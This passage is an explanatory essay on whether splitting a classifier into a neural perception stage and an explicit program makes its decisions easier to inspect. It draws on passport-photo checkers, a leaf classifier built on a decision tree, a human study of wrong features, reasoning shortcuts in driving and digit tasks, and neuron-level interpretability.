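# Does splitting a model into neural perception and an explicit program make its decisions easier to inspect?

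## What it means to split perception from decision, and to inspect the result

A two-stage model is a classifier that works in two steps. A neural network, the perception stage, turns an image or a text into a list of named features. A separate decision stage then computes the answer from that list. Write x for the input, M for the network, s for the list of features and P for the decision stage. Then s = M(x) and y = P(s), or in one line:

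y = P(M(x))

An end-to-end network maps x to y without such a list. It usually has many intermediate values, but nobody chose their meanings beforehand, and nothing in its training ties a particular value to a word a person would use.

Suppose a passport office wants software to accept or reject the photographs that applicants upload. An end-to-end network would learn from past photographs and officials' verdicts on them, and would output "accept" or "reject". A two-stage model would first output values such as "eyes: open", "mouth: closed", "background: plain" and "lighting: uneven". It would then apply a rule that accepts a photograph if the eyes are open, the mouth is closed, the background is plain and the lighting is even. This applicant could see that uneven lighting caused the rejection and retake the photograph in more even light.

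Some software already measures such features. The University of Reading's *Why Your Passport Photo Matters More Than You Think* describes OFIQ, an open-source program that scores a face image on sharpness, head pose, open eyes, closed mouth and other components of an international standard. OFIQ also outputs an overall quality score.

Besides a rule of this kind, the decision stage can also be a decision tree, a few lines of Python, a layer of numerical weights or a request to another model. *Data-Efficient Learning with Neural Programs* (Solko-Breslin, Choi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "neural program" for any network followed by ordinary code or by a call to a large language model. This broad definition matters for inspection because reading a four-line rule is very different from reading a language model.

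### Where the design came from

The split draws on neuro-symbolic learning, which joins neural networks to logic or programs. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) cite attempts from the early 1990s in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*. Training was the practical obstacle. A dataset typically pairs each input with the final answer and leaves out the features in between, so the error in the answer has to travel back through P before it can correct M. DeepProbLog, a system from 2018, and the later Scallop made this possible by requiring P to be a logic program in a language with suitable derivatives. Solko-Breslin and colleagues removed that requirement with a method that runs P on guesses sampled from M and learns from the results. For example, M can learn to read handwritten arithmetic without labels for the individual symbols. Given "1 + 2" and the known value 3, M might guess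 7, plus and 2. P then returns 9, and training lowers the probability of reading the first symbol as a 7.

Concept bottleneck models come from computer vision and usually do rely on such labels. Systems were using human-named attributes to recognise faces and animals as early as 2009, but end-to-end networks soon overtook them in accuracy, and the idea gained a reputation for sacrificing accuracy for interpretability. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived it with a simple method that resizes one layer of an ordinary network to have one unit per concept and adds a penalty during training whenever a unit's output differs from the human annotation. For knee x-rays, the concepts were ten clinical variables, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The best versions graded arthritis on a four-level scale with a root-mean-square error of 0.418, against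 0.441 for an end-to-end network, so using named concepts did not reduce accuracy on that task.

In *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) proposed prompting a large pretrained model for the features and passing them to a program, instead of training M.

The same authors give the usual argument for the design, which is that a person can examine the intermediate symbols and "the program offers a faithful explanation of the output". An explanation is faithful if it describes how the model actually computed its answer, so a plausible story added afterwards does not qualify, even if it is persuasive. Stein and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a question about a computer-drawn scene. Their system wrongly gave "rubber" as the material of a green cylinder. The list of features showed that the perception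 stage had recorded the cylinder as rubber, so the fault was in perception and the program needed no repair.

Supporters of the design acknowledge a limit to this argument. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) regard such models as typically interpretable by design, provided that the symbolic reasoning stays reasonably small and the symbols mean the same thing in both stages. Even then, the explanation is faithful only to the step from s to y, and how the network got from x to s remains unexplained.

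### Four tests of inspection

"Easier to inspect" is too vague to test. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) points out that researchers have no agreed, task-independent measure of interpretability, so they commonly use three proxies: how accurate the answers are, how accurate the concepts are, and whether the answers improve when someone supplies the true concepts. Researchers can compute all three without showing the model to any users. It seems better to ask four questions separately.

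1. Grounding: does each feature respond to what its name says?
2. Sufficiency: does the answer depend on the displayed features and on nothing else?
3. A readable decision stage: can a person read P, or at least replay it?
4. Use: does a person who sees the features predict, correct or judge the model better than a person who does not?

A model can pass one of these and fail another. Suppose a passport checker applies the rule above without exception, but its "eyes: closed" feature really responds to shadow. Anyone can replay its decisions, but some of the reasons will be false. Suppose the eye detector is then fixed, but the verdict comes from a separate network that looks at the whole photograph. Every displayed feature is then true, but none of them determines the outcome. If the office instead sends the four correct features to a language model for a verdict, the features are grounded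 and are all the model receives about the photograph, but nobody can read how it gets from them to the verdict. And a checker with sixty correct measurements and an open rule might still not help an applicant take a better second picture.

In December 2016, Richard Lee, a 22-year-old engineering student of Asian descent, ran into what may have been a grounding problem. He uploaded a photograph to the online checker of New Zealand's Department of Internal Affairs and got a message that his eyes were closed, though they were clearly open, according to Reuters' *New Zealand passport robot tells applicant of Asian descent to open eyes* (2016). A spokesman said that closed eyes were the most common error, that Lee had received a generic message, and that the lighting in his picture was uneven. When Lee telephoned, he was told the reason was a shadow in his eyes and "uneven lighting", according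 to Newshub's *Passport blunder sees photo rejected for 'closed eyes'* (2016).

Two different faults could explain these facts. The software may have mistaken shadowed eyes for closed ones, which would mean the feature did not detect what it was named for. Or it may have registered the poor lighting correctly and sent a stock message, which would mean the stated reason was not the real reason for the rejection. Neither outlet reported how the software worked, so it may not have been a two-stage model. Still, the reason on Lee's screen was easy to read, and it did not help him tell which fault had occurred.

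In an ordinary logic program, the programmer chooses both a feature's name and its meaning. In a trained model, the name is only a label on an output, but Marconato and colleagues warn that people still assume it matches what the output means. A network trained only on final answers can learn wrong meanings that still produce right answers, a failure known as a reasoning shortcut.

The obvious check is to compare the features with human labels on new inputs. Koh and colleagues do this, with the caveat that a skewed test set can hide a spurious correlation. If everyone with closed eyes in the test photographs also sat in shadow, a shadow detector would appear to detect closed eyes. It also helps to check groups of people separately. Biometric Update's *OFIQ community reviews early results of biometric quality assessment tool* reports that Johannes Merkle of secunet, a company that works on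 OFIQ, said the tool's detection of open eyes and closed mouths showed no demographic bias. Lee's experience shows why such bias is the right thing to measure, but this assurance comes from the developer.

The features are sufficient if any two inputs that yield the same features also receive the same answer, that is, if M(x₁) = M(x₂) implies y₁ = y₂. Any model of the form P(M(x)) with a deterministic P meets this condition for the values that M passes to P, but the values shown to the user may differ from these. Koh and colleagues distinguish their design from two similar ones. In one, a network predicts the concepts and the answer side by side from the same input, so editing a concept does not change the answer. In the other, the final step receives the raw input along with the concepts, so nobody can isolate the effect of a single concept.

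Face-image software can be ambiguous in the same way. According to the overview *Face Image Quality Assessment*, quality components "may contribute" to the overall score "and/or facilitate actionable feedback". An applicant could therefore receive advice about a component that played no part in the score. There is a smaller mismatch when the screen shows "eyes: open" but the decision stage receives 0.83. The number can carry information that the label doesn't, which researchers call leakage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes how a decision stage that relies on this information makes the concepts harder to interpret and corrections to them less effective.

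Sufficiency is a property of the model and does not guarantee a good list of features. If the passport office forgot to include glare on spectacles, a strictly sufficient checker could never reject a photograph for glare. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that lists are usually incomplete outside the laboratory, that a strict bottleneck then reduces accuracy, and that designers should sometimes let extra information through. This is reasonable if accuracy comes first, but the user can then no longer reconstruct the decision from the list. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that an incomplete list cannot fully explain a strict model's predictions either.

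The readability of the decision stage varies more than the diagrams in papers suggest. The passport rule has four conditions and fits in a sentence. In the knee x-ray model of Koh and colleagues, P is itself a small neural network with three layers. A radiologist can rerun it with different values for the ten clinical variables and see how the grade changes, but there is no rule to read. Inspection also depends on access. eu-LISA's *OFIQ FAQ* says that the standard defines no overall quality score threshold for rejection, and that the threshold depends on the system and the use. Whoever runs the system therefore decides this last step, and an applicant can inspect it only if the operator publishes it.

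Much of the evidence on use comes from interventions, in which someone changes a feature by hand and reruns the decision stage. In an example from Koh and colleagues, a radiologist notices that the model has recorded an image artefact as a bone spur, sets that value to "absent" and obtains a new grade. She can also intervene without correcting an error, for example to learn that the model would not have predicted severe arthritis if it had recorded a normal joint space. Because an intervention only changes a value inside the model, it doesn't show what causes arthritis. Swelling may accompany arthritis without causing it, and correcting the "swelling" value can still improve the prediction.

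Correcting a system's description of an image can make its classification much more accurate. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests a system that describes an image in words and then classifies the description. The researchers took test images from the 20 classes that the system most often got wrong and added one suitable concept to each caption. Accuracy rose by 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points, including a rise from 60.6 to 72.8 percent on a set of flower photographs. But they chose the added concept using the image's true class, which a user unsure of the answer would not know. The result is good evidence that the classifier responds to the words in the caption, but only a study with people can show whether they can find and fix a wrong feature. Similarly, the University of Reading advises that a photo checker should name the failed requirement, because a bare notice of failure has limited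 value. This advice is sensible, but it is not based on any reported trial with applicants.

### Inspecting an end-to-end network after training

A passport office that chooses an end-to-end network can still examine the network's decisions with other tools, so the two-stage design has to be compared with those tools. The most familiar is the saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that most affect the output. On Lee's photograph, it might highlight the area around the eyes, but an official could not tell from the map alone whether the problem was an eyelid or a shadow.

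A probe is a simple model that a researcher trains to read a concept off a network's internal values. In Koh and colleagues' x-ray study, probes on the end-to-end network recovered the ten clinical variables with a root-mean-square error of 0.68, while the outputs of the concept bottleneck models had an error of about 0.53. So the end-to-end network contained some of the information, but in a less accessible form. Even if a probe can recover a concept, the network may not use it.

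More ambitious methods start from neurons, the single units whose values a network computes layer by layer. For years neurons seemed a poor starting point because one neuron can respond to unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) gave the standard example, a neuron in the image network Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers turned instead to sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few entries from a much longer list. They hoped that each entry would have one meaning.

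In 2026 several groups returned to studying neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, showed that the neurons of language models give as sparse a description as the autoencoders do, and built a method that uses neurons to trace the causes of an output. In October Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, made a much broader claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative values as two separate "poles". From preliminary audits of the open language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. In 2023 a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis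 and adds that the percentages depend on the threshold for counting weak activity.

Work from Anthropic's fellowship programme supports part of this. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the output. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This finding covers only what a neuron adds to the output, and a neuron can add the same thing in seemingly unrelated contexts. One neuron in their study promotes the word "John" both for a password-cracking tool and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

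The four tests apply to these methods too, and the evidence on grounding is fairly good. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons, and a judge model used them to predict with 95 percent accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage. The comparison passages were random text, which is easier to rule out than text that nearly fits the description, and Tigges, Kowal and colleagues accept that some neurons mix meanings. The study's evidence on sufficiency is approximate. Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of the targeted neuron activations raised the model's prediction error by 2.9 percent, so the strong ones carry most of the computation but not all of it.

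The two-stage design's clearest advantage is that its decisions are easier to read. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply to Goodfire, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token (a word or piece of a word) to keep the increase in error within the same 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the number grows from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. A person can check the four conditions in the passport rule, but nobody could retrace a decision through that many neurons, even if each had a clear description.

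Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that neurons help an auditor find hidden behaviours in finetuned models. The neurons generally detect harmful text better than keyword search does, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Both uses require access to the model's internals. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, remarks that outsiders cannot know whether the Goodfire techniques work on models with unpublished architectures, and a customer who can only send requests to such a model cannot try them.

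An office can also combine the two approaches. The perception stage M is itself an end-to-end network from pixels to features, and Marra and colleagues suggest tracing its circuits to learn how it produces its symbols. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu (2021) applied after-the-fact methods to concept bottleneck models in this way and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input.

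## A leaf classifier with a decision tree

Solko-Breslin and colleagues built a program that identifies a plant from a photograph of a single leaf. It is a simple, complete example of the two-stage design. Their dataset covers 11 species, with 330 photographs for training and 110 for testing. The perception stage is a small image network with four convolutional layers, which slide filters over the picture. It takes a scaled-down photograph and outputs the leaf's margin (its edge), shape and texture. The decision stage is a decision tree that predicts the species from these three values.

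The network chooses among six margins, five shapes and four textures, so it can describe a leaf in 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 ways. The tree comes from the Landscape Plant Database, a reference for identifying plants by their leaves. DebugML, the blog on which the researchers explained their method, prints it as fifteen logic rules:

| Margin | Shape | Texture | Species |
|---|---|---|---|
| serrate | any | any | *Ocimum basilicum* (basil) |
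| indented | any | any | *Jatropha curcas* (physic nut) |
| lobed | any | any | *Platanus orientalis* (oriental plane) |
| serrulate | any | any | *Citrus limon* (lemon) |
| entire | ovate | any | *Pongamia pinnata* (pongam) |
| entire | lanceolate | any | *Mangifera indica* (mango) |
| entire | oblong | any | *Syzygium cumini* (jamun) |
| entire | obovate | any | *Psidium guajava* (guava) |
| entire | elliptical | leathery | *Alstonia scholaris* (blackboard tree) |
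| entire | elliptical | rough | *Terminalia arjuna* (arjun) |
| entire | elliptical | glossy | *Citrus limon* (lemon) |
| entire | elliptical | smooth | *Punica granatum* (pomegranate) |
| undulate | elliptical | any | *Terminalia arjuna* (arjun) |
| undulate | lanceolate | any | *Mangifera indica* (mango) |
| undulate | oblong, obovate or ovate | any | *Syzygium cumini* (jamun) |

A serrate margin has teeth like a saw, a serrulate one has very fine teeth, an entire one has none, and an undulate one is wavy. A lanceolate leaf is shaped like a spearhead. An ovate leaf is egg-shaped with the wide end at the stalk, and an obovate leaf has the wide end at the tip.

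### One leaf, read twice

Stein, Naik and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Programming in the Age of Foundation Models*, give the readings for one lemon leaf. A network they trained with Scallop, the logic-programming system mentioned earlier, reported a serrulate margin, an elliptical shape and a smooth texture. The tree has a rule for serrulate margins, so it correctly returned "lemon".

Anyone with the table can see that the tree didn't use shape or texture to reach this answer. To check the answer, they only have to look for fine teeth along the leaf's edge. If they change the margin to "entire" to see how much the answer depends on those teeth, and leave the other two values alone, the tree returns "pomegranate".

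The researchers also tried the tree with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general-purpose model from Google, prompting it to name the three features. For the same leaf, its output was an entire margin, an ovate shape and a glossy texture, and the final answer was wrong. A reader who spots the fine teeth can set the margin to "serrulate", rerun the tree and get "lemon". But she would also get "lemon" if she left the margin alone and changed the shape to "elliptical", because the tree has a second rule for lemon leaves that are entire, elliptical and glossy. So a corrected answer doesn't prove that she corrected the right feature, and she has to look at the leaf to check.

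The table also shows a discrepancy in the study. Stein and colleagues print "guava" as the result of Gemini's reading, but the published tree classifies an ovate leaf with an entire margin as pongam, and only obovate leaves as guava. They also call the texture reading crucial to the right answer, although the published tree doesn't use texture once the margin is serrulate. They may have used another version of the tree, or the figure may contain an error. A reader can find the mismatch in a minute without access to the software.

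### Learning features that nobody labelled

The training photographs are labeled only with species names, so the network has to learn all three features from these labels. Solko-Breslin and colleagues train it with the sampling method mentioned earlier, which they call ISED (infer, sample, estimate, descend).

Suppose the next training photograph shows a lemon leaf, and the network is still unsure about it. In the infer step, the network assigns a probability to each possible value:

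- margin: entire 0.5, serrulate 0.4, the other four 0.1 between them
- shape: elliptical 0.6, ovate 0.4
- texture: smooth 0.6, glossy 0.4

In the sample step, ISED draws complete descriptions from these probabilities and runs the tree on each. The researchers drew 100 per photograph, but three are enough to show the method:

- entire, elliptical, smooth gives pomegranate, with probability 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.18
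- serrulate, elliptical, smooth gives lemon, with probability 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.144
- entire, elliptical, glossy gives lemon, with probability 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.12

In the estimate step, ISED adds up the probabilities for each species. Lemon gets 0.144 + 0.12 = 0.264 and pomegranate gets 0.18. ISED rescales these totals and compares them with the target, 1 for lemon and 0 for every other species. In the descend step, it adjusts the network's weights to reduce the difference.

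After rescaling, only the ratio between the two totals matters, and it has a simple form:

0.264 / 0.18 = (0.4 / 0.5) + (0.4 / 0.6)

The first fraction is "serrulate" over "entire", and the second is "glossy" over "smooth". "Elliptical" occurs in all three samples, so it cancels out. The network can improve by outputting more "serrulate" and less "entire", or more "glossy" and less "smooth", and this training step pushes it to do both. Neither the label nor the tree contains any information about whether this leaf has teeth.

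Other photographs rule out some of the network's possible errors. If it called every leaf serrulate, it would misclassify every pomegranate. But any visible difference between lemon and pomegranate leaves would be enough, and colour or vein pattern would work as well as the edge. Marra and colleagues describe this as a problem of identifiability: the final labels are consistent with meanings the designer never envisioned.

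ISED needs only the tree's output for each sampled description. Scallop instead uses the logic rules to find which combinations of features prove each species, keeps the most probable proofs, and differentiates their probability with respect to the network's outputs. It therefore needs no random samples, but it learns from the same species labels and can miss the same errors.

The feature names are only loosely tied to the outputs here. The published tree has an "indented" margin and a "rough" texture, while the paper's list for the language-model version of the task has "dentate" and "medium" instead. Swapping these names would not affect training when the tree is the decision stage, because the algorithm treats every name as an arbitrary token. But a person can look for roughness on a leaf and would hardly know how to look for "medium".

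### Accuracy with the tree

ISED classified 82.32 percent of the test leaves correctly, averaged over ten runs, and Scallop 81.13 percent. The gap between them is little more than one leaf in 110, and the results varied by about four percentage points from run to run, so neither method is clearly better. DeepProbLog reached 39.70 percent. (The results table on DebugML gives it 81.13 as well, apparently a copying error.)

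A network that went straight from photograph to species did somewhat worse. Solko-Breslin and colleagues report its score only as a difference from another system's, which works out to about 76 percent. On this small dataset, requiring the network to go through three named features did not reduce accuracy and may have increased it. The tree supplies knowledge about the species that a network might not learn from 330 photographs.

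Every system used the same decision tree, so the rules were as readable in the least accurate system as in the most accurate, and reading them could not show which system to trust. NASR, another training method, reached only 16.41 percent accuracy with the tree, when guessing among 11 species would give about 9. IndeCateR, a method that also relies on samples, rose from 40.38 percent in the blog post to 78.71 in the paper after the researchers removed one function from the end of its network.

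The paper says that methods which predict the species directly are "data-inefficient, inaccurate, and harder to understand". It tests accuracy on the leaves, and data efficiency on sums of handwritten digits, where it compares its method with another two-stage method. It does not test whether direct methods are harder to understand. Even the appendices report no experiment on whether people understand the leaf classifier better, and the study had no human participants. *Scallop* (2023), the paper on the Scallop language, lists interpretability among its research questions, but answers with a demonstration on one benchmark unrelated to leaves.

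The claim is plausible for the tree, since a reader can follow its fifteen rules. For the whole classifier, it depends on whether a leaf that the network labels serrulate really has fine teeth.

### Ten people look at the leaves

The dataset has no feature labels, so Stein and colleagues asked people about the leaves' features. They took all the leaves that the Scallop system classified correctly and Gemini, using the same tree, classified incorrectly. From these they drew 15 questions each about margin, shape and texture, using only leaves for which the two systems had reported different values for the feature in question.

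Ten people hired through the survey platform Prolific answered all 45 questions. Each question asked whether Scallop's value for the leaf was correct and included a short description and a small picture of the feature. The researchers counted "yes" as agreement with Scallop and "no" as agreement with Gemini, but did not tell the participants this.

The participants judged Scallop's prediction of the leaf's margin wrong in 58.8 percent of cases, its shape in 60.0 percent and its texture in 46.7 percent. The denominators are unclear, because neither 15 leaves nor 150 complete answers can produce 58.8 percent. Some answers may be missing, or there may have been a different number of questions about margins.

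The study also measured how far the participants agreed with one another, using Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa equals 1 when people always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. It was 0.32 for margin, 0.34 for shape and 0.05 for texture. Yes and no were about equally common here, so these values mean that two people gave the same answer about two times in three for margin and shape, and barely more than half the time for texture. People could not tell a leaf's texture from these photographs, so we can learn almost nothing about Scallop from the 46.7 percent for texture.

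The result for margin and shape is more informative, though still modest. People called 58.8 and 60.0 percent of the values wrong, slightly more than the 50 percent expected from random guessing. If the features had matched what people see, people should rarely have called the values wrong.

Stein and colleagues call this behaviour "symbol hallucination", meaning that the network outputs a feature that does not appear to be in the image, and the program turns it into the right answer. The term includes reasoning shortcuts, but it also covers cases where the program is imperfect and reaches the right answer only from a wrong description of the image.

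### How much the disputed leaves can show

The 45 questions cover only leaves that Scallop classified correctly and the other system got wrong, and only features on which the two systems disagreed. Scallop's values were probably better on the features where they agreed. Because the sample was selected this way, its 58.8 percent error rate for Scallop's margins can't be generalized to all of the classifier's output.

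However, the disputed leaves are a substantial share of the data. Scallop classified 81.1 percent of leaves correctly, while Gemini with the tree classified 40.5 percent correctly. If both were tested on the same leaves, Scallop must have been right and Gemini wrong on at least 40 percent of them.

The same study's summary table gives the leaf task a score of 0.16 for how often Scallop produced the true features. The score again covers only leaves that Scallop got right and Gemini got wrong, so it does not mean that 16 percent of all Scallop's leaf descriptions are correct. A score of 1 would mean that Scallop's advantage came entirely from reading the features correctly. The paper marks 0.16 as a result of the human check but does not explain the calculation. It may be the product of the shares of margins and shapes that people accepted, since 0.412 × 0.400 is about 0.16. That calculation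 would rely on errors in margin and shape being independent and would leave out texture.

The published tree raises another difficulty, which Stein and colleagues do not discuss. They chose leaves on which Scallop and Gemini disagreed about a feature, whether or not that feature had affected Scallop's answer. On the lemon leaf described above, the systems disagreed about margin, shape and texture, but only the margin affected the answer. For any leaf that the network labels serrate, indented, lobed or serrulate, a wrong shape or texture does not change the predicted species, and training does little to correct it. Some of the "wrong" shapes in the survey may have been errors of this kind. They would still mislead a user who reads the whole description, but they would not be false reasons for the answer.

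The participants also had limited expertise and time. The study required a high-school education and English as a first language, but no botanical training. The average participant finished in 6 minutes and 16 seconds, or about eight seconds per question. A botanist with a larger picture might find fine teeth that they missed. A "no" did not necessarily favour Gemini, because a participant might have rejected both values.

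### Whether the tree or the network is at fault

In defence of the network, the tree may require features that no photograph shows. Stein and colleagues note that its instructions are meant for identifying leaves in the field, where a person can turn a leaf over, flatten it and feel its surface. In a photograph, texture depends heavily on the lighting, and a fold can change the apparent shape. In one of their examples, a folded leaf looks oblong, and Gemini labelled it that way. Scallop called it elliptical, which is correct for the species and led to the right answer.

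The structure of the tree supports this defence. Seven of the 11 species have only one rule, so the system can name one of them only if it reports every feature value in that rule. For example, it can answer "basil" only if it has reported a serrate (toothed) margin. If people look at a correctly classified basil leaf and see no teeth, their description contradicts the tree as well as the network, and any perception stage that described the leaf as they did would get the species wrong. This probably explains part of Gemini's low score. A more recent model might not do much better, since it could not detect a texture that the photograph doesn't show.

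But the network had only the photograph, so if the teeth are invisible there, it must have inferred "serrate" from something else. It may have learned to recognise basil by its overall look and then output the margin value that the tree requires for basil. The explanation "basil, because the margin is serrate" would then be circular, since the network inferred the margin from having recognised basil. A user would see the same explanation from a network that did examine the leaf's edge.

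An experiment could separate the two by digitally smoothing the edge of a serrate leaf, leaving everything else in place, and checking whether the reported margin changes. None of these studies did this. The nearest evidence comes from Stein and colleagues, who added slight random noise to the images. The trained system lost 11 percentage points on leaves and the prompted system lost 6, which the researchers regard as a sign that trained networks overfit their dataset. But the trained system started with twice the accuracy, and both lost roughly a seventh of their score, so the leaf results are weak evidence of overfitting.

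Another response is to label some of the features, and *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) shows that this can take only a few labels. The network turns each image into a point in an abstract space, and a labelled example marks where a feature value belongs. The closer a new image lies to a value's example, the more likely it is to receive that value. During training, the network's predictions have to both satisfy the program and be consistent with these distances, so the network can no longer reassign the names freely.

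With one labelled example per feature value, this method raised DeepProbLog's F1 score for correct features from 4 to 96 percent on a task with handwritten digits, and from 25 to 94 percent on a task with patterns of simple shapes. F1 counts both missed and false detections. Marconato and colleagues add that the method's guarantee depends on images that share a feature value forming a cluster separate from the others. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) points out that these systems still need a hand-made training objective for each new task.

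Labelling photographs for the leaf classifier would take little work, because there are only 15 feature values and a single photograph can illustrate a margin, a shape and a texture at once. Stein and colleagues already included 17 worked examples in their prompts to Gemini, five for margin, nine for shape and three for texture. Labels would probably help most with margin and shape, where people agree to some extent. They would do little for texture, because the labellers would disagree. It would be better to photograph the leaves differently or to drop texture from the decision tree, although without texture the tree could not distinguish pomegranate from the blackboard tree.

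### The leaf classifier on the four tests

The leaf classifier's decision stage is easy to read. Its fifteen rules fit on half a page, none uses more than three features, and a reader can work out by hand what any change would do. This readability doesn't depend on how well the perception stage works.

It also passes the test of sufficiency, provided that the network picks one value for each feature before the tree runs. Some systems pass on the probabilities instead. In the training example above, the most probable description was entire, elliptical and smooth, which the tree maps to pomegranate. DeepProbLog adds up the probabilities of all the descriptions that lead to each species. That would give lemon 0.4 for a serrulate margin plus 0.12 for the entire, elliptical and glossy combination, or 0.52, against 0.18 for pomegranate. The system would answer "lemon", while a screen that showed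 only the most probable values would describe a pomegranate leaf. For a reader to reproduce the answer, the screen would have to show the probabilities as well.

The system's terms have not been shown to be grounded, and most of the evidence suggests they are not. Nothing in its training ties "serrulate" to fine teeth, and in the disputed cases people rejected the margins and shapes it reported more often than they accepted them. The tree or the photographs may be partly to blame, but a user who relies on the stated reason is misled either way. A proper test would need a botanist's labels for a random sample of leaves.

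Nobody has tested whether people can use the tree. The ten participants judged single features and never saw the tree, predicted an answer or corrected one. Their judgments suggest that people without training would find it hard to correct the classifier. To correct a wrong species, a user first has to see which feature is wrong, and these participants often disagreed about a feature even with a description and a picture beside the leaf.

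## Traffic and digit tasks: right answers from wrong features

The leaf studies could not show whether the network, the tree or the photographs were at fault. Traffic scenes and handwritten digits are easier to study because people agree on whether a picture contains a pedestrian or whether a digit is a 3, and researchers can work out from the program alone which wrong features would still give right answers.

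Marconato and colleagues' main example is a driving task simplified from BDD-OIA, a dataset of dashcam pictures. A network outputs two features, "red light" and "pedestrian", and the program is a single rule: stop if the light is red or a pedestrian is present. The training pictures are labeled only with the correct action, so the network could learn to swap the two features, identifying every pedestrian as a red light and every red light as a pedestrian. The car would still stop and go at the right times, so no test of its actions, however large, would reveal the swap.

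The swap causes errors when someone reuses the network with a different rule. An ambulance on an emergency call may pass a red light but must stop for people, so an engineer keeps the network and changes the rule to "stop if a pedestrian is present". The new rule is correct, but when someone crosses in front of the ambulance, the network outputs a red light and no pedestrian, and the ambulance drives on.

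### Defining and counting shortcuts

Write g for the true features of an input and α(g) for the features that the network reports. For a network that reads everything correctly, α(g) = g. A reasoning shortcut is an α that meets two conditions:

- α(g) ≠ g for at least one combination of features g
- P(α(g)) = P(g) for every g that occurs in the training data

The second condition means that the program P gives the same answer from the reported features as from the true ones. This simplest form of the definition applies to networks that assign one value to each feature. Marconato and colleagues extend it to networks that spread probability over several values.

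The definition lets us count the shortcuts in the driving task. Two yes-or-no features have four combinations. Only one, no red light and no pedestrian, means "go", so the network has to report it correctly. The other three all mean "stop", and the network can report each as any of the three. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible readings, of which 26 are shortcuts. If the network also reports green lights, which the rule doesn't use, six combinations mean "stop" and two mean "go", giving 6⁶ × 2² = 186,624 possible readings.

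A digit task shows how shortcuts arise from gaps in the data. The network sees pairs of handwritten digits, reads each image separately and outputs a number from 0 to 9, and the program adds the two numbers. Training includes only four sums:

0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5, 2 + 4 = 6

The first sum forces the network to read "0" as 0, and the second then forces it to read "1" as 1. The other two leave some freedom. If the network reads "2" as a, it has to read "3" as 5 − a and "4" as 6 − a. Every a from 0 to 5 works:

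| a | "2" read as | "3" read as | "4" read as | Digits that share a reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 6 | "0" and "2" |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 | "1" and "2" |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | none (correct) |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | "2" and "4" |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | "1" and "3" |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 | "0" and "3", "1" and "4" |

Six readings fit the data perfectly and one of them is right.

The number of shortcuts depends on what the network can output. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, find only two shortcuts in the same four sums, because they allow only the outputs 0 to 4. If they also require each digit to have a different reading, they find none. A network that takes in both images at once can report any pair of digits with the right total. The four sums have 1, 2, 6 and 7 such pairs, which gives 1 × 2 × 6 × 7 = 84 readings.

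### Symmetric rules and missing combinations

The driving task has shortcuts even if the training data cover every possible scene, because its rule is symmetric. "Red or pedestrian" means the same as "pedestrian or red". Many natural rules have symmetries like this. In CLE4EVR, a benchmark with computer-drawn objects, the program checks whether two objects match in colour, shape and material. A network that calls all red things blue and all blue things red will still get every match right. In an extreme case from Marra and colleagues, a network sees three digits and is trained only on the rule that the first two must add up to the third. It can satisfy this rule by reading every image as 0.

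With other rules, a network can get every answer right only if its features are right. Marconato and colleagues compare two programs for a pair of features that are each 0 or 1. One computes 2C₁ + C₂, which gives a different answer for each of the four combinations, so any wrong feature produces a wrong answer. The other computes "C₁ or C₂" and, like the driving rule, can give right answers from wrong features.

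The misreadings in the digit task come more from the data than from the rule. Adding a single sum, 0 + 2 = 2, to the data would force the network to read "2" correctly, which would in turn lead it to read "3" and "4" correctly.

One way to look for shortcuts is to check that no two names can trade places. Takemura and colleagues prove that a task without shortcuts always passes this check, provided that each output has its own name, but that a task with shortcuts can pass it too. In their example, a network labels three symbols 0, 1 and 2, and the program checks only that each symbol comes one step after the previous one in the cycle 0, 1, 2, 0. Swapping any two labels breaks the rule, but moving all three one step along the cycle does not.

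### How hard it is to rule shortcuts out

Takemura and colleagues also studied how much computation an audit of a task can require. They treat the program and the training data as a puzzle whose solutions are the possible readings, and they assume that the auditor knows which reading the designer intended. They prove three results:

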